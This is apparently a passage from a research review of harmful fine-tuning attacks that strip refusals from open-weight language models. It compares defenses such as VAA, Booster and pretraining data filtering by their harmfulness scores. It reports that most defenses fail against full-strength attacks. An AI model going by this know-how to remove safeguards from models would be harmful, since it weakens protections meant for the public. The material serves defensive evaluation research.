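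Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs with a defense, by 0.37 on average. In Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528. Some defenses largely held, and the smallest rise in any run was 0.022. One of these defenses, VAA, which trains against small weight changes, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model started with much lower general ability than the undefended one (0.425 against 0.664). Each run used a single seed, and a longer attack might have broken this defense too.

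*TamperBench* searched more widely over training settings. For each of 21 open models, Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful result among settings that lowered the model's score on a knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. Every model, including five with built-in defenses, reached at least 0.74 on the same kind of harmfulness scale.

Hardening did help against a weaker attack with at most 64 updates and 2% harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of Booster, a defense that resembles the small-gradient part of BECON, the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version they tried still scored at least 0.82. Hardening could therefore help a provider that limits training and screens out most harmful examples, even though it gives little lasting protection to open weights.

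*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Its models appear to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies tried. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the most heavily filtered model lasted 126 steps at the highest learning rate, about twice as long as the best unlearning method, although the two used different base models. Filtering can limit what a model knows about a dangerous subject, but it doesn't make the model's refusals harder to remove.
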